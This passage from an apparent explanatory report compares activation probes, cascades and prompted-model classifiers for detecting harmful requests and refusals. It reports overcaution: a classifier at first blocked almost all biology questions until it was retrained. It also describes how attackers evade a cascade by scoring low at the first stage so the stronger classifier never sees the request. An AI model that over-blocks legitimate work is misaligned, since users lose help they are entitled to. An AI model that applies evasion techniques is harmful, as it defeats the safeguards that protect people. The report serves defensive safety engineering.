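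The evidence that the probe made the system more robust is much weaker. If the production system were as vulnerable as the earlier cascade, testers would have found 1.7 vulnerabilities on average in 198,000 attempts, and one or none about half the time. Even if it were as vulnerable as the oldest system, they would have found one or none about 12% of the time. The systems also guarded different models, and the researchers changed the questions and the testers' rewards over time. The production system's false alarm rate was also no better than the rates of the two systems before it. Most of the drop from the first published version's 0.38% came before researchers added the probe.

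Kramár and colleagues used two thresholds for Gemini. Their cascade accepts the probe's classification when the score is very low or very high, and sends the remaining prompts to a prompted model. Sending about 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower error than either the probe or Flash alone, but beyond a certain point, sending more raised the error again. They also report beating Flash alone at about one fiftieth of its cost, which can be consistent with the 8% figure because prompts vary enormously in length and therefore in cost. The uncertainty is large, and most of the confidence intervals overlap.

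McKenzie and colleagues' cascade sent the prompts whose probe scores were closest to the median to a second classifier, then averaged the two scores. Sending 40% of prompts to a finetuned Llama-3.1-8B worked as well as sending all of them. The cascade generally needed two to three times less compute for the same performance, but it didn't beat the prompted Llama-3.3-70B.

Sending the requests with scores nearest the median to the second stage suited the test data, which were half high-stakes and half not, so the median score lay near the boundary between the classes. In real traffic, the median request is plainly harmless, so the same rule would send thousands of ordinary requests to the second stage and leave out the suspicious ones. A deployed harm detector should instead pass on requests that score above a threshold, as Anthropic's does.

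Every cascade also gives attackers a new target. If an attack gets a low enough score from the first stage, the stronger classifier never processes it, so averaging the two scores doesn't help. Cunningham and colleagues, whose test attacks came from people who had been attacking other classifiers, warned about this in 2025. Anthropic argues that a model's internal features are harder to manipulate than its output. McKenzie and colleagues are less confident and cite work in which targeted attacks defeated linear probes, though such attacks often need access to the model's weights. Only tests with attackers who know the first stage's design can settle whether a particular system is vulnerable.

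### Why different errors help

Two classifiers with the same accuracy are more useful together if they make different mistakes. Suppose each one's scores have a standard deviation of 1 within both the harmful and the harmless class. Let $d_1$ and $d_2$ be the distances between the class averages for the two classifiers, and $\rho$ the correlation between their scores within a class. Averaging the two scores also averages the distances, but it shrinks the spread to $\sqrt{(1+\rho)/2}$. Measured in units of the new spread, the distance is

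$$d = \frac{d_1+d_2}{\sqrt{2(1+\rho)}}.$$

The table shows the effect for two classifiers with $d_1 = d_2 = 2$, each with an AUROC of 0.92.

| Correlation | Combined distance | Caught at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (same as one classifier) | 2.00 | 37% |
| 0.9 | 2.05 | 39% |
| 0.5 | 2.31 | 49% |
| 0 | 2.83 | 69% |

A second classifier adds almost nothing if it nearly copies the first, but even a weaker one can help if its errors are different enough. With $d_1 = 2$ and $d_2 = 1$, the average has a distance of 2.12 at a correlation of 0, which is better than the first classifier alone, but only 1.73 at a correlation of 0.5, which is worse. A team should therefore choose the weights on validation data rather than assume that an equal average is best.

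This agrees with the published results. McKenzie and colleagues improved on their probe by combining it with a finetuned one-billion-parameter model that was worse than the probe alone. Cunningham and colleagues got better results from combining Haiku 4.5 with the probe than with the smaller finetuned model. They chose the mixing weights on the test set, which makes the gain look somewhat larger than it would on new attacks, but weighting the two equally worked almost as well.

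The correlation also explains why a cascade sometimes beats its second stage alone, even without averaging. Cunningham and colleagues saw this in 2025 and attributed it to uncorrelated errors. With a low threshold, the first stage removes many requests that the second would have flagged by mistake, but few real attacks.

### The case for using a language model instead

Some researchers who build probes think that a language model is usually the better classifier and that probes suit only particular cases. Good evidence supports this view. Without training on any labels, prompted models had the lowest overall error in the Gemini comparison and the highest average AUROC in the high-stakes comparison. A team can also adapt a prompt to a new policy in minutes, whereas a probe or a finetuned model needs new labels.

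These researchers make exceptions for four situations:

- The probed model is already running, so the probe is almost free. Kramár and colleagues put the cost of their probes at less than one ten-thousandth of a language model's.
- The model's own answer may not be trustworthy, for instance when the question is whether it is being deceptive.
- The model has the necessary knowledge, but nobody can find a prompt that draws it out. Labeled examples can then convey the intended distinction better than a description.
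- The model's stated confidence is unreliable, and a probe gives better probabilities.

For harm detection, the first exception matters most, and it supports putting a probe in front of a language model more than using a probe alone. The third could matter when the boundary is subtle, as it is between medical and weapons-related biology. The wide range of results in *When Benchmarks Lie* shows that performance can depend heavily on the prompt's wording, but labeled examples can help choose a good prompt as well as train a probe.

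Probes may also be useful in the second stage, where a language model could take a probe's score as input along with the text. Anthropic does something similar by adding scores together.

### Letting the consequences set the threshold

The acceptable number of false alarms depends on what happens to a flagged request. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with classifiers that send flagged requests to a less capable model instead of refusing them. For cybersecurity, the first stage reads the model's activations and the second is a classifier that makes the final decision, according to SC Media's *Mythos-level Fable model released to public*. The safeguards triggered in just under 5% of sessions. That rate is far above 0.05%, but it is measured per session instead of per exchange and covers many more topics, and each trigger disrupts the user much less.

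Better rules can reduce false alarms even when the method stays the same. Fable 5 initially blocked almost all biology questions. Over several weeks, Anthropic rewrote the rules for what its biology classifier should flag, generated new training data from them and retrained the classifier. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that this cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in Anthropic's tests. Few architecture changes could have done as much, because the old classifier was designed to flag many of those questions.

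### Changes for a refusal detector

A team building a refusal detector first has to decide whether to detect when the model will refuse or when it should refuse.

To predict what the model will do, the team needs labels from that model's own behavior. The team can run each prompt several times and record how often the model refuses, since many borderline prompts get different answers on different runs. These labels are easy to collect, so the team rarely faces the label shortage that might favor a probe over finetuning. After every model update, the team has to collect the labels again and reset the threshold, because the new version may refuse different prompts.

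The choice of backbone matters more for detecting refusal than for detecting harm. A separate model has to learn from examples when the protected model refuses, while a probe on the protected model can use the activations that lead to the answer. A fair comparison between probing and finetuning therefore requires finetuning a copy of the protected model. The probe should usually read the last token before the answer begins, where Zhao and colleagues found that prompts group by whether the model refuses them.

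The test set has to include many harmful prompts that the model answers and many harmless prompts that it refuses. Suppose 475 of 1,000 test prompts are harmful and refused, 475 are harmless and answered, 25 are harmful and answered, and 25 are harmless and refused. A perfect harm detector would predict refusal with 95% accuracy on this test while getting all 50 exceptions wrong. The team should collect a few hundred exceptions of each kind, using jailbreaks and harmless prompts that sound harmful, and report accuracy on each group separately. Refusals for other reasons, such as missing information, need to be a separate group.

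If the team only wants to count refusals after they happen, it can classify the text of the answers. That is an easier task, and a prompted model is a sensible first choice.

A detector of what the model should refuse depends on the operator's rules, which may forbid harmless requests and permit some risky ones. People should label the prompts by those rules, without looking at what the model did. The held-out groups should include whole rules as well as categories of harm. The prompted model has an advantage on a rule missing from the training data, because the team can put the rule in the prompt. A probe or a finetuned classifier can apply the new rule only if that rule resembles the ones in its training data.
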